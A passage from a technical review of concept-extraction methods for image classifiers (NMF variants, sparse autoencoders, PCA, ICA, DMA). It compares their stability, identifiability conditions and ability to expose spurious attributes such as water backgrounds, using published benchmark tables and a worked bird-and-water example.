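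The FACE paper tests its method only on images that the network had classified correctly, so any mistake must come from the reconstruction. The largest failure it highlights for CRAFT is on the class "train" from COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. A ResNet-34 recognised only 40% of the trains when CRAFT's reconstructions replaced the real activations, but recognised all of them with FACE's reconstructions.

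The table gives averages for ResNet-34. Bhusal and colleagues computed the deletion score by removing concepts one at a time, starting with the most important, and averaging the resulting loss of accuracy. A higher score means the top-ranked concepts matter more to the prediction.

| Dataset | Method | KL divergence | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ICE | 0.359 | 0.484 |
| ImageNet | CRAFT | 0.240 | 0.752 |
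| ImageNet | FACE | 0.220 | 0.891 |
| CelebA | ICE | 0.212 | 0.365 |
| CelebA | CRAFT | 0.110 | 0.604 |
| CelebA | FACE | 0.021 | 0.635 |

FACE has the best scores throughout, though its lead in deletion on CelebA is smaller than CRAFT's variation between runs. ACE, which Bhusal and colleagues tested separately on ImageNet, had a deletion score of 0.510, slightly above ICE's.

The KL penalty may not have produced the improvement on ImageNet, where Bhusal and colleagues recommend a λ of 10⁻⁵. An effective penalty should lower the KL divergence as λ increases, but the divergence was 0.302 at every setting from 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻⁵, then rose to 0.420 at 0.1 and 1.744 at 10⁵. Differences in the optimisation may explain much of the gap between FACE and CRAFT. For the class "golf", changing only FACE's starting values moved the deletion score from 0.39 to 0.92. However, replacing the KL term with a squared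 error on the class scores lowered the ImageNet deletion score from 0.891 to 0.824, which is some evidence that the KL term helps. The penalty probably had a larger effect on CelebA, where λ was 10⁵.

FACE also has a mathematical guarantee, but it is rather weak at the KL values FACE reached. By Pinsker's inequality, the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities add up to at most √(2 · KL). At the average KL of 0.220 on ImageNet, this bound is 0.66, so up to a third of the probability could still move from some classes to others.

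Ordinary NMF directions can keep most of the information that separates the classes, even if the original head misclassifies the reconstructed activations. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2024) used NMF to extract 3,000 concepts from all of ImageNet and trained a new classifier on them. The new classifier reached 79.0% or 79.6% accuracy, depending on the version, compared with 80.9% for the original network. This gives little evidence of how the original network uses the concepts, because the new classifier learned its own weights for them.

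FACE's main weakness for finding spurious attributes is that it leaves out misclassified images, such as landbirds on water that the network calls waterbirds. In the remaining images, waterbirds and water usually appear together, so one direction that blends them could preserve the predictions as well as two separate ones.

Bhusal and colleagues report one suggestive case. For the CelebA class "gray hair", CRAFT highlighted hair, while FACE highlighted facial features, which they think the network really relies on. They may be right, but nobody had independently established what this network used. They acknowledge that they did not test whether people understand the concepts, and in their presentation they list detecting spurious features as future work.

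### Semi-NMF and convex NMF for transformers

FACE, like CRAFT, needs non-negative activations. Many recent image models are transformers. *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* (2024) points out that transformers use GELU, a smoother function than ReLU that lets some negative values through. Ordinary NMF cannot reconstruct those values.

Ding, Li and Jordan (2008), in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, proposed two variants of NMF that accept negative activations. One of them, semi-NMF, keeps the coefficients non-negative but allows negative values in the directions. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) applies semi-NMF to models that process both images and text, with a penalty that keeps most coefficients at zero. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) uses ordinary NMF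 for ResNets and semi-NMF for vision transformers.

Allowing negative entries in the directions brings back some of the ambiguity that NMF removes. In the running example, semi-NMF could replace bird and water with (2, −1, 1), which is two birds minus one water, and (−1, 2, 1), which is two waters minus one bird. These also rebuild all three patches perfectly with positive coefficients. The patch with only a bird gets 4/3 of the first direction and 2/3 of the second. An auditor who had named the second direction "water" would therefore wrongly conclude that this patch contains water. The sparsity penalty might help, because the original directions need fewer non-zero coefficients.

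Convex NMF instead requires every direction to be a combination of real activations with non-negative weights. This keeps the directions close to the data, but it also means the method cannot subtract one activation from another. If every patch with water also contains some bird, any direction that includes water will also include some bird. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization in Dimensionality Reduction* (2024), a survey, describes both variants as relaxed versions of k-means.

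### How sparse autoencoders work

A sparse autoencoder uses a small neural network to calculate the coefficients. Its encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix of weights E, adds a constant b_k for each concept, and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero:

u = σ(aE + b)

The decoder then rebuilds the activation as uVᵀ, as in the other methods. Gradient descent trains E, b and V together to reduce the reconstruction error. In the plain version, σ is a ReLU, and a penalty on the size of the coefficients keeps most of them at zero. TopK autoencoders keep only the K largest coefficients, and JumpReLU autoencoders set those below a threshold to zero.

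The encoder computes the coefficients in a single pass, whereas non-negative least squares solves for the best ones. Suppose an encoder has learned the correct weights for the bird and water example. For the activation (3, 0, 1) from the previous section, it calculates 2.33 for bird and −0.67 for water. The ReLU then sets the water coefficient to zero but leaves the bird coefficient at 2.33. Non-negative least squares would lower the bird coefficient to 2.

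The encoder is less precise but faster. Sparse autoencoders learn from small batches, so they can handle far more activations than standard NMF software. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on all 1.28 million ImageNet images, usually with five times as many concept directions as the layer had neurons. For a layer of 768 neurons this means 3,840 directions, compared with the ten that Vitry and colleagues extract for one class. With more directions, an unexpected cue is more likely to get its own, but someone then has to find that direction among thousands.

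### Stability across seeds

Fel and colleagues compared several methods, each with 2,000 concepts, on DINOv2, a transformer trained on unlabeled images. They ran each method four times, changing only the random seed, which fixes a program's random choices. To measure agreement between runs, they paired each direction from one run with a direction from another and averaged the cosine similarities. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

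| Method | Variance explained | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 |
| Plain sparse autoencoder | 83.9% | 0.710 |
| TopK autoencoder | 89.5% | 0.542 |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 89.9% | 0.539 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 89.3% | 0.927 |

The ordinary sparse autoencoders rebuilt the activations much better than either form of NMF, but their directions depended heavily on the seed. Fel and colleagues suggest that an average near 0.5 means half of the concepts survive a new run and the other half are replaced. The average alone cannot establish this, because it would be the same if every concept survived but changed considerably. Either way, an auditor who finds a background direction in one run cannot count on finding it in the next.

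Archetypal autoencoders are meant to solve this problem with a restriction like that of convex NMF. Fel and colleagues summarise the activations with 32,000 fixed k-means centres. Every concept direction must be a weighted average of these centres, though the relaxed version allows a small deviation. They report that the relaxed version was about as stable as NMF and explained almost as much variance as a TopK autoencoder. It also recovered known objects better.

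*Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes this stability to a shared starting point rather than to the archetypal restriction. In the code that Fel and colleagues published, the weights start as an identity matrix, so the first direction starts at the first centre, the second at the second, and so on. If all runs also share the same centres, they start from identical directions whatever their seeds, and their final agreement cannot show that the restriction brings different starting points together. *Ablating Archetypes* also criticises how Fel and colleagues measured stability. *Aligned Training* (2026) repeats the objection, but it comes from the same research group and is not independent support. It also proposes a different training method, which made autoencoders for a language model agree better between seeds.

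This objection seems sound, and it is a reason to be careful about NMF too. CRAFT takes its starting values from a singular value decomposition (SVD) of the activations, so two runs on the same data begin in nearly the same place and will agree. Changing the data is a harder test. When Bhusal and colleagues extracted FACE's "golf" concepts from different subsets of images, the directions had a stability score of 0.84 with SVD-based starting values and 0.64 with random ones.

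Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, examined which autoencoder features change between random seeds. The stable features contributed most to reconstructing activations and preserving predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and responded mostly to rare surface details. They also found that several unstable features can span the same small subspace in every run, even though the individual directions differ. If these findings also hold for image classifiers, a rare spurious cue is likely to be among the unstable features, and an auditor might do better to compare groups of directions than single ones.

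### Cues that are nearly constant or rare

A spurious attribute is often nearly constant within a class, like the water behind 95% of waterbirds. Suppose a cue adds the same vector c to a share f of the activations, independently of everything else. If PCA leaves the cue out, its error increases in proportion to the cue's variance, f(1 − f). NMF does not subtract the mean, so leaving the cue out completely would increase its error in proportion to f.

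| Share of activations with the cue (f) | Cost of ignoring it in PCA | Cost of ignoring it in NMF |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0475 | 0.95 |
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.05 |

PCA is therefore as unlikely to represent a cue found in 95% of activations as one found in 5%. NMF favours large and frequent directions, which is a more accurate description than Bhusal and colleagues' statement that it also favours directions of high variance. It will almost certainly reproduce a frequent cue, but it may not give the cue its own direction, because it can include some of the water cue in every bird direction instead. In k-means, a constant cue likewise shifts all the centres by the same amount and creates no cluster.

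Cropping makes the amount of water vary between patches, which helps all of these methods separate the water from the bird. Cropping helps less with an attribute like "Male".

Another option is to analyse all classes together. Only 26% of the Waterbirds training images show water, so the variance f(1 − f) rises from 0.048 among waterbirds to 0.19 overall. This should make the background much easier for PCA to find. It should also help sparse autoencoders like those Fel and colleagues trained on standardised activations, because standardising removes the mean. But the differences between the birds also become larger and compete for the same directions.

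Rare cues are difficult for all the methods. With only ten directions, NMF usually reduces its error more by splitting a common concept in two than by representing a cue found in 5% of patches, unless that cue changes the activations greatly. k-means gives a rare cue its own cluster only if the patches containing it lie far from the rest. FACE could favour a rare cue that strongly affects predictions, but its penalty is averaged over a set of images that leaves out those the model gets wrong because of the cue.

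Even if a rare cue gets a direction, class-wide importance scores can hide it, so Fel and colleagues also calculated each concept's importance for each image. For the ImageNet class "lemon", the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of images. Another concept, which they describe as a pile of round, yellow objects, was most important in far fewer, and the network classified only 40% of those correctly. An auditor could look for spurious attributes by checking the network's accuracy on the images where each concept matters most.

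## When a decomposition can recover a true attribute

A factorisation can rebuild every activation perfectly and still return the wrong directions. Identifiability means that, under stated conditions, a method must return the true factors, though possibly in a different order or at a different scale. Neither difference changes what a direction represents. For NMF, the conditions concern which patches the data include and which neurons respond to which concepts.

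### Two exact answers for the same patches

If every patch now shows some of both earlier directions, bird = (1, 0, 1) and water = (0, 1, 1), then the pair (3, 1, 4) and (1, 3, 4) fits the patches just as well.

| Patch | Activation | Coefficients of bird and water | Coefficients of (3, 1, 4) and (1, 3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly bird | (3, 1, 4) | 3 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Mostly water | (1, 3, 4) | 1 and 3 | 0 and 1 |
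| Equal amounts | (2, 2, 4) | 2 and 2 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Both pairs rebuild all three patches exactly and without negative numbers, so the NMF objective is zero for both. Many other pairs work too, such as (5, 1, 6) and (1, 5, 6). The pair the software returns depends on its starting values. A penalty on non-zero coefficients would favor the mixed pair over the true pair, because the mixed pair has two coefficients equal to zero and the true pair has none.

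The patches in the original example, (2, 0, 2), (0, 3, 3) and (2, 1, 3), have only one exact non-negative factorisation with two directions, apart from scaling. The first patch contains a bird and no water, so its second neuron is at zero. NMF cannot subtract, so any direction that helps to rebuild this patch must also have a zero there. In all three patches the third neuron equals the sum of the other two, and both directions in an exact factorisation must follow the same rule. Only multiples of (1, 0, 1) satisfy both requirements. The water-only patch determines (0, 1, 1) in the same way.

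### Pure patches and silent neurons

Donoho and Stodden, in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, explain the ambiguity geometrically. Each activation vector can be drawn as an arrow from the origin. The non-negative combinations of two directions fill the wedge between them, and with more directions they fill a cone. The cone has to contain every activation vector, since otherwise some coefficient would be negative. It also has to stay in the region where every neuron's activation is non-negative.

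The mixed patches occupy a narrow wedge that runs from three parts bird and one part water to one part bird and three parts water. The widest permitted wedge runs from pure bird to pure water. Any wedge that contains the narrow one and fits inside the widest one is an exact solution. If the data include pure patches, the two wedges coincide and there is only one solution.

*Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis and Rajkó, 2022) gives the exact requirement for two concepts. Some patch must contain only the first concept, and another only the second. Some neuron must also respond to the first concept but not the second, and another to the second but not the first. In the example, these are the first two neurons.

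With more concepts, it is still enough for each concept to have at least one patch where it is the only concept present and at least one neuron that only it activates. Mathematicians call this property separability, and it can hold for the coefficients (the patches), the directions (the neurons), or both. Gillis and Rajkó consider separability of both a rather strong condition and say that most data sets do not satisfy it.

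Donoho and Stodden prove that a decomposition can be unique even without pure examples. They worked with raw images, so pixels take the place of neurons. Their proof requires that each part have a pixel that lights up only when that part is present, and that the collection contain every combination of parts. Their test collection, Swimmer, has 256 small pictures of a stick figure with four limbs, each in one of four positions, so all 4⁴ combinations occur. Lee and Seung's algorithm recovered all 16 limb positions, even though no picture shows a limb alone.

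NMF did not recover the torso, which appears in every picture, as a separate component. Instead, several of the limb components contained traces of it. NMF could likewise mix water into the bird components if every patch contained water.

### What a background-only patch settles

An auditor looking for a background shortcut needs the water direction more than the bird direction. Gillis and Rajkó show that NMF can determine one direction uniquely even when it doesn't determine the others. Suppose we add the water-only patch (0, 3, 3) to the three mixed patches but no bird-only patch. The water direction must now be (0, 1, 1), because the new patch lies on an edge of the permitted wedge. The other direction could still be anything from pure bird to (3, 1, 4).

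Cropping matters a lot because a few patches that show only waves can determine the water direction. Patches that show a bird without any background are harder to obtain, but the water direction does not depend on them.

The water coefficient depends on which other direction the factorisation returns. If the two directions are (0, 1, 1) and (3, 1, 4), the factorisation rebuilds the patch (3, 1, 4) with a water coefficient of zero, even though the patch contains one unit of water. That unit is already included in the second direction, which the auditor would call "bird". An auditor could therefore find the exact water direction and still underestimate how often water is present.

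Gillis and Rajkó's result also requires that, with ten concepts, at least nine neurons are silent for water and the other nine concepts produce linearly independent patterns on those silent neurons. Exact silence is uncommon after global average pooling, because a channel's average is zero only if the channel is zero at all 49 positions of a 7-by-7 grid. If the neurons are nearly silent, the possible water directions may differ only slightly, so the lack of exact silence is probably less of a problem than a lack of background-only patches.

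Cropping cannot isolate a cue that is spread over the object. Every patch of a man's face may carry some evidence for "Male", but it also shows skin, hair or an eye. This may be one reason Vitry and colleagues found only a weak match with "Male" on CelebA. In the version of Colored MNIST with a coloured background, a corner patch shows only colour, whereas in the version with coloured digits, every coloured patch also contains part of a stroke.

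### Patches that are nearly pure

Perfectly pure patches are sufficient, but when there are three or more concepts, a weaker requirement is enough. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018) calls it the sufficiently scattered condition. The coefficient vectors must spread widely enough to touch every face of the permitted region but need not reach its corners.

For example, suppose there are three concepts, each patch contains two of them in amounts of 3 and 1, and each neuron responds to two of them with strengths of 3 and 1. If all six arrangements occur among the patches and among the neurons, the factorisation is unique, even though every patch mixes two concepts. If the amounts in each patch were 1 and 1, the patches would be too close together to satisfy the condition.

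Every activation in this example is strictly positive. Donoho and Stodden concluded that strictly positive data always allow many factorisations. That is true for two concepts or for as many concepts as neurons, but not in general.

The condition is of limited help in practice. *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022) notes that the coefficients often satisfy it because they contain many zeros, but the directions often do not. Gillis and Rajkó add that checking the condition is NP-hard in general.

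Minimum-volume NMF selects, among all exact solutions, the one whose directions enclose the data most tightly. It needs the condition to hold only for the coefficients. The condition requires every concept to be absent from some patches, and with ten concepts, each must be absent from at least nine. Water easily meets this requirement because patches of sky or sand don't contain it, but a tint that covers every image can't meet it because it is present in every patch.

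Even a tiny amount of noise can completely change the recovered directions if the patches only just satisfy the basic condition. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (Barbarino, Gillis and Saha, 2025) proves that the method still gets close to the true directions if the noise is small and the patches are more widely scattered than that condition requires. The error grows in proportion to the noise when the patches are almost pure.

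Choosing the tightest fit relies on nearly pure patches being present. Given the three mixed patches from the table, minimum-volume NMF returns the wrong pair, (3, 1, 4) and (1, 3, 4). Vitry and colleagues use ordinary NMF, which does not select the tightest fit, so its solution depends on the starting values. Gillis and Rajkó noted that running an algorithm from several different starting values can help detect that a solution is not unique. CRAFT's usual starting values hardly differ between runs, so repeating the run with them would not reveal the ambiguity.

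### Attributes that occur together

None of these conditions requires the concepts to be statistically independent. PCA and independent component analysis (ICA) both depend on such an assumption. ICA looks for directions whose coefficients are independent of one another.

In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) specify what the two methods can recover. They assume that K true attributes, present in amounts z, produce an activation e = Dz, where D is an invertible K-by-K matrix. A method returns a matrix M, with one direction per row, and succeeds if Me equals z up to the order and scale of its entries.

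PCA recovers the attributes if they are uncorrelated, have unequal variances, and lie in perpendicular directions. ICA works with any invertible D, but the attributes must be fully independent and at most one may be normally distributed.

Both methods fail on dependent attributes. PCA always produces uncorrelated coefficients, so they cannot equal the true amounts of waterbird and water if those amounts are correlated. ICA assumes independent coefficients, so it has the same problem when the amounts are dependent. A spurious attribute is by definition correlated with the class, so an analysis that covers all classes violates the assumptions of both theorems.

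Analysing one class at a time does not make bird type and background independent. The model classifies landbirds as waterbirds mainly when they are on water, so among the images it classifies as waterbirds, those without a waterbird nearly always have a water background. Cropping adds a dependence opposite to the original correlation, because a patch filled with water has little room for a bird.

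Leemann and colleagues propose disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA), a criterion that uses the pixels instead of the statistics. It assumes that a small change in one attribute alters only pixels that no other attribute alters in that image. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the encoder's outputs with respect to the pixels, the method searches for an M such that the rows of MJ are non-zero at different pixels. The theorem also assumes that the encoder's outputs stay the same under any change in the image that does not come from the attributes. Under these assumptions, DMA recovers the attributes however strongly they are correlated, as long as they still have separate directions in the network.

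A variant, independent mechanism analysis (IMA), requires only that the rows of MJ are perpendicular. This does not rule out arbitrary divisions, so IMA needs a further condition. For example, perpendicular rows alone would not determine whether a plain sky is split into left and right halves or into upper and lower halves.

A bird and its background occupy different pixels, so the DMA assumption is plausible for Waterbirds. It is much less plausible for "Male" and blond hair, because changing a person's apparent gender in a photograph usually changes the hair as well.

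Two artificial datasets confirmed the theory. In one, each attribute affected its own pixels, and only DMA recovered the attributes perfectly. The other violated the DMA assumption but met the conditions for IMA, and only IMA succeeded on it.

Leemann and colleagues then used Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated scenes with six known attributes. They measured recovery with the DCI score, which is 1 if every direction predicts exactly one attribute and every attribute has exactly one direction. They tested the methods on each combination of four types of autoencoder and three pairs of correlated attributes. DMA gave the best score in eleven of the twelve cases, up to 29% better than the autoencoder's own coordinates, while PCA lowered the score in all twelve.

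Their classifier experiment is closer to the problem of shortcuts. The network had to distinguish eight classes, defined by object colour, wall colour, shape and orientation. Floor colour was correlated with wall colour but didn't define the classes, so it was a spurious attribute. In the table, s is the typical difference between the two colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, so a smaller s means a stronger correlation.

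| Correlation of floor and wall colour | ICA | PCA | DMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.652 | 0.343 | 0.369 |
| s = 0.2 | 0.311 | 0.373 | 0.392 |
| s = 0.15 | 0.309 | 0.376 | 0.411 |
| s = 0.1 | 0.409 | 0.238 | 0.435 |

ICA did well on independent attributes, scoring 0.652, but its score halved when the attributes were correlated. DMA scored highest in all the correlated cases, but its lead over the runner-up was small, and no method came near 0.652. Leemann and colleagues attribute the partial recovery at s = 0.1 to the two colours becoming almost a single attribute, which makes the remaining task easier.

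In a test on an autoencoder with normally distributed attributes, DMA kept its advantage only up to a correlation of 0.85. Leemann and colleagues suspect that the network had merged the two attributes beyond that point, in which case no choice of M could separate them. Vitry and colleagues use benchmarks with a correlation of 0.95, but a classifier may not merge attributes at the same correlation as the autoencoder.

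Leemann and colleagues did not test NMF. In principle, NMF could still find the right directions at a correlation of 0.95, because the 5% of exceptions may include the patches it needs. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *From Isolation to Entanglement* that no method can separate two completely correlated concepts without further assumptions, but that a couple of exceptions to the correlation are enough in theory.

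In practice a couple of exceptions may not be enough. Mueller and colleagues generated sentences with four labelled properties, such as tense and sentiment, and varied the correlation between pairs of them. They tried to recover the properties from two language models. Linear classifiers trained with labels, and one type of sparse autoencoder, got worse once the correlation reached about 0.5. Another type, trained on the differences between pairs of sentences, was unaffected even at a correlation of 1. This result may also hold for images if an auditor can obtain pairs that differ in only a few properties, such as the same bird on two backgrounds.

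The choice of audit set matters for the same reason. Vitry and colleagues allow it to differ from the training data and suggest using deployment images or targeted stress tests. These images could supply more of the missing combinations, and an auditor does not need to know in advance which correlation they will break.

### Tests with known attributes

The theorems describe idealised data. Researchers measure how often decompositions recover ordinary attributes in real networks by comparing the directions with labels that the decomposition did not use.

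Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, used computer-generated pictures from the CLEVR dataset. Each picture showed one red, green or blue sphere, cube or cylinder. They decomposed the activations of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. NMF concepts detected the colours and shapes well, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.907, which means that a picture with the attribute scored higher than one without it about 91% of the time.

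They also tested whether the concepts combine properly. If the "red" and "sphere" concepts are correct, a simple linear model should be able to identify red spheres from their two scores. The table gives the mean average precision of these models, where 1 is perfect.

| Source of the directions | CLEVR | Bird photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Averages of labelled images | 1.000 | 0.808 |
| PCA | 0.981 | 0.663 |
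| ACE (k-means) | 0.834 | 0.651 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.780 | 0.629 |
| Random directions | 0.568 | 0.445 |

The NMF concepts beat random directions, so they contained information about the combinations, but they did much worse than the labelled concepts. The mixed pair from the start of this section shows how a concept can pass the first test and fail the second. The coefficients of (1, 3, 4) in the three patches are 0, 1 and 0.5, which rank the patches correctly by the amount of water, so a detection score would be perfect. But for a new patch with only water, (0, 3, 3), the best reconstruction from non-negative least squares is about 0.81 × (1, 3, 4), which includes some bird.

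PCA's good result on CLEVR fits the theory. All nine combinations of colour and shape occur in the images, and Stein and colleagues found that the labelled directions for colour were roughly perpendicular to those for shape. Both conditions favour PCA, and a spurious correlation would remove them.

Fel and colleagues tested their archetypal autoencoders on twelve sets of synthetic collages. Each collage combined four objects from a set of 9 to 20, and each method could use exactly as many directions as there were objects. For each object, they chose the direction that best indicated whether it was present. On ResNet-50 activations, the chosen directions were 96% accurate for the archetypal autoencoder, compared with 84% for ICA, 83% for semi-NMF and PCA, and 82% for a TopK autoencoder.

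The lower scores are less impressive than they look, because always answering "absent" is right 80% of the time when a collage contains four different objects out of 20, and 56% of the time when it contains nine. The archetypal restriction alone cannot explain the autoencoder's lead, because convex NMF restricts its directions in a similar way and had the lowest score, 76%. Like the ROC-AUC, this measure shows how well a direction detects an object but does not establish that the direction is free of other objects.

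Fel and colleagues also compared the directions with the classifier's weights for each class. For ResNet-50, the average best match was 0.62 with the largest relaxed archetypal autoencoder and 0.31 with a TopK autoencoder of the same size, where 1 is a perfect match. The higher score is encouraging for finding directions that the classifier uses, but it does not help much with shortcuts, because the weights for "waterbird" may themselves combine bird and water.

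In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) did a harder test on real photographs. They ran ImageNet images through DINOv3, a transformer trained without labels, and learned directions from its activations. They then checked whether the directions matched hand-labelled objects, such as people and toilets, in the everyday scenes of ADE20K. The match is scored by average precision, which is 1 if a direction ranks every patch of an object above all other patches.

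| Method | Mean average precision | Classes with average precision of at least 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.031 | 2.6% |
| PCA | 0.093 | 7.9% |
| Semi-NMF | 0.088 | 7.9% |
| Plain sparse autoencoder | 0.224 | 26.4% |
| Best sparse autoencoder | 0.389 | 57.6% |

The autoencoders had an advantage over PCA because they had 16,384 directions and PCA had 256. The number of directions doesn't fully explain the results, though, because K-means had 16,384 clusters and did worst. The best K-means cluster for "person" responded to roads. Semi-NMF found recognisable directions for persons and toilets but missed most other classes.

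Even the best autoencoder had no reasonably good direction for about 40% of object classes. PCA and semi-NMF had far smaller reconstruction errors than k-means but recovered few classes, so accurate reconstruction did not guarantee recovery. In a second test, on photographs of fish, Beattie and colleagues found that body parts covering more patches were easier to recover than rare ones. This agrees with the earlier argument that giving a rare cue its own direction does little to improve a factorisation.

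These results do not transfer directly to an audit of one class. ADE20K has many kinds of object, while images predicted to be waterbirds contain a few things that recur, so ten directions could cover a frequent background quite well. However, none of the three tests deliberately made one attribute predict another, which is what defines a shortcut.

### No guaranteed direction for an artefact

Pahde and colleagues are therefore right that a factorisation need not produce a direction for the artefact an auditor is looking for. The uniqueness theorems do not answer their objection, because the conditions are hard to verify. For example, an auditor has to recognise the background as a separate attribute to know that the data include background-only patches. The theorems also assume an exact factorisation with the true number of concepts, but users pick a round number such as ten. *A Unifying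 Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) lists mismatch between the assumed model and the data as a problem for future work.

The objection matters more for some artefacts than for others. Pahde and colleagues distinguish well-localised objects, such as rulers and band-aids in skin photographs, from effects with no specific location, such as a slight colour shift caused by a particular scanner. A crop can show a ruler without a lesion, so NMF has a good chance of isolating the ruler if enough images contain one. But every crop from the scanner has the colour shift along with whatever else it shows, so NMF may spread the shift over all the other directions, as it did with Swimmer's torso.

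Labels avoid part of this difficulty. Mueller and colleagues found that classifiers trained with labels recovered known concepts much better than autoencoders did at correlations up to 0.9, and they recommend supervised methods for anyone who already knows what to look for. If an auditor who doesn't know finds a direction that clearly shows water, they can test whether the head uses it. If no direction shows water, the network may still use it.

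## How alignment between a direction and an attribute is measured

Other people need a way to check an auditor's claim that a direction "clearly shows water". Vitry and colleagues check such claims in four ways on benchmark datasets, where the attribute is known. They measure the angle between a concept direction and a reference direction, the share of background in the patches where the concept is strongest, and the correlation between the concept and the attribute labels, and they have software name the concept. They use the angle only on Colored MNIST and the background share only on Waterbirds, so neither score can be compared across datasets.

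### Cosine similarity with a reference direction

The cosine similarity of a concept direction w and a reference direction v is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(w, v) = (w · v) / (‖w‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity needs only the two vectors, but its scale is easy to misread. NMF directions have no negative entries, so the cosine between two of them is never below zero and is often well above zero for unrelated concepts. In the running example, bird (1, 0, 1) and water (0, 1, 1) share the third neuron, so their cosine is 0.50. The mixed direction (1, 3, 4), one part bird and three parts water, has a cosine of 0.97 with water.

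A reference estimated from labels can have negative entries, which lower the highest score a non-negative direction can reach. Suppose a fourth neuron responds to land, so that replacing land with water changes the activation by (0, 1, 1, −1). The concept (0, 1, 1, 0) scores 0.82 against this reference, and no non-negative direction can score higher. A fixed threshold, such as the 0.55 that Vitry and colleagues use on Colored MNIST, may therefore be stricter for some references than for others.

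### Classifier weights and differences of means

The standard reference is the weight vector of a linear classifier trained to detect the attribute. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, show that this vector can point well away from the attribute. The classifier is trained only to separate two sets of images, so its weights also have to cancel unrelated variation ("distractors" in the paper). In the running example, the weights (−1, 2, 1) detect water perfectly, because their dot product is 3 with water and 0 with bird. Adding water to a picture does not lower the first neuron's activation, so the −1 only cancels birds. The cosine between these weights and the water direction is 0.87.

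The error can be larger, as in a two-dimensional example from the same paper where the attribute shifts activations along one axis and a distractor spreads them along a slanted line. If the line is at 45 degrees to the attribute's axis and there is little other noise, the best classifier's weights point almost 45 degrees away from that axis, a cosine of about 0.71.

Pahde and colleagues propose a pattern-based direction instead. It reverses the regression and predicts each neuron's activation from the label. For a yes-or-no label, the solution is a difference of means:

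v = (mean activation with the attribute) − (mean activation without it)

Distractors cancel out of this difference if they are equally common in both sets of images.

To compare the two kinds of reference, Pahde and colleagues made images with known true directions by adding timestamps to some skin photographs, brightening some X-rays of hands, and generating cartoon birds with swappable parts. The true direction for an image was the change in its activation when they added or removed the property. In VGG16, an older convolutional network, the pattern-based direction was closer to the true one at all 13 convolutional layers on all three datasets, while the classifier weights separated the images better. The comparison somewhat favours the pattern-based direction, because averaging the true directions over many images also gives a difference of means.

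They also retrained the networks to stop using the artefact by penalising sensitivity along the estimated direction. VGG16's accuracy on skin photographs that all had a timestamp rose from 28% to 69% with the pattern-based direction, but only to 30–37% with four kinds of classifier weights. This is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on how they defined the true direction. They still recommend classifier weights for deciding whether an attribute is present in an image.

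Neither kind of reference is reliable when the distractor is correlated with the attribute, and a spurious attribute is by definition correlated with its class. Suppose 95% of the labelled images with water show a waterbird, but 5% of those without water do. The difference of means is then (0, 1, 1) + 0.9 × (1, 0, 1) = (0.9, 1, 1.9). The table gives the cosine of three concept directions with this reference and two others.

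| Concept direction | Difference of means, balanced images | Difference of means, correlated images | Classifier weights (−1, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water (0, 1, 1) | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Bird (1, 0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| Mixed (1, 3, 4) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.72 |

With the correlated images, the mixed direction scores higher than the true water direction, and the bird direction scores almost as high. The classifier weights rank the three directions correctly, but only because this example has no noise. To fix this, one can balance the labelled images so that each class appears equally often with and without the attribute. On Colored MNIST, one can go further and recolour the same digit.

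### References that detect the surroundings

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how much references learned from ordinary photographs depend on such correlations. They used a ResNet-50 and 148 kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and buildings. For each object, they trained a linear classifier on 50 images with the object and 50 without. They then trained a second classifier using only images without the object, to distinguish 50 in which the first classifier had wrongly detected it from others.

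On new images, half of which contained the object, the first classifiers were right 81% of the time and the second 74%. The average cosine between the two weight vectors was 0.62. For comparison, the classifiers for "sink" and "toilet", two different objects found in similar rooms, had a cosine of 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that accuracy is an unreliable sign that a reference represents its attribute. They attribute most of the overlap to spurious correlations. This may overstate the role of those correlations, because the images that a horse classifier mislabels as horses may include cows, which have legs and fur like horses and also appear in pastures.

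The second, more direct experiment kept the objects in the test images but replaced the backgrounds with random ones. Accuracy fell from 83% to 55%, where guessing gives 50%. The accuracy of pattern-based directions fell similarly, from 80% to 54%. Part of the drop may come from the odd look of the edited images. However, the accuracy of directions trained to match the object's outline fell only from 63% to 59%, so the backgrounds probably account for much of the drop.

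More labelled images helped the classifiers but not the pattern-based directions. If 99 of 100 horse pictures show grass, one horse on a beach barely changes the mean, but a classifier can adjust its boundary to fit that picture. An audit of Waterbirds has the reverse problem. The attribute is now the background and the bird is what appears with it, so a reference for "water" learned from the training images could easily include waterbirds.

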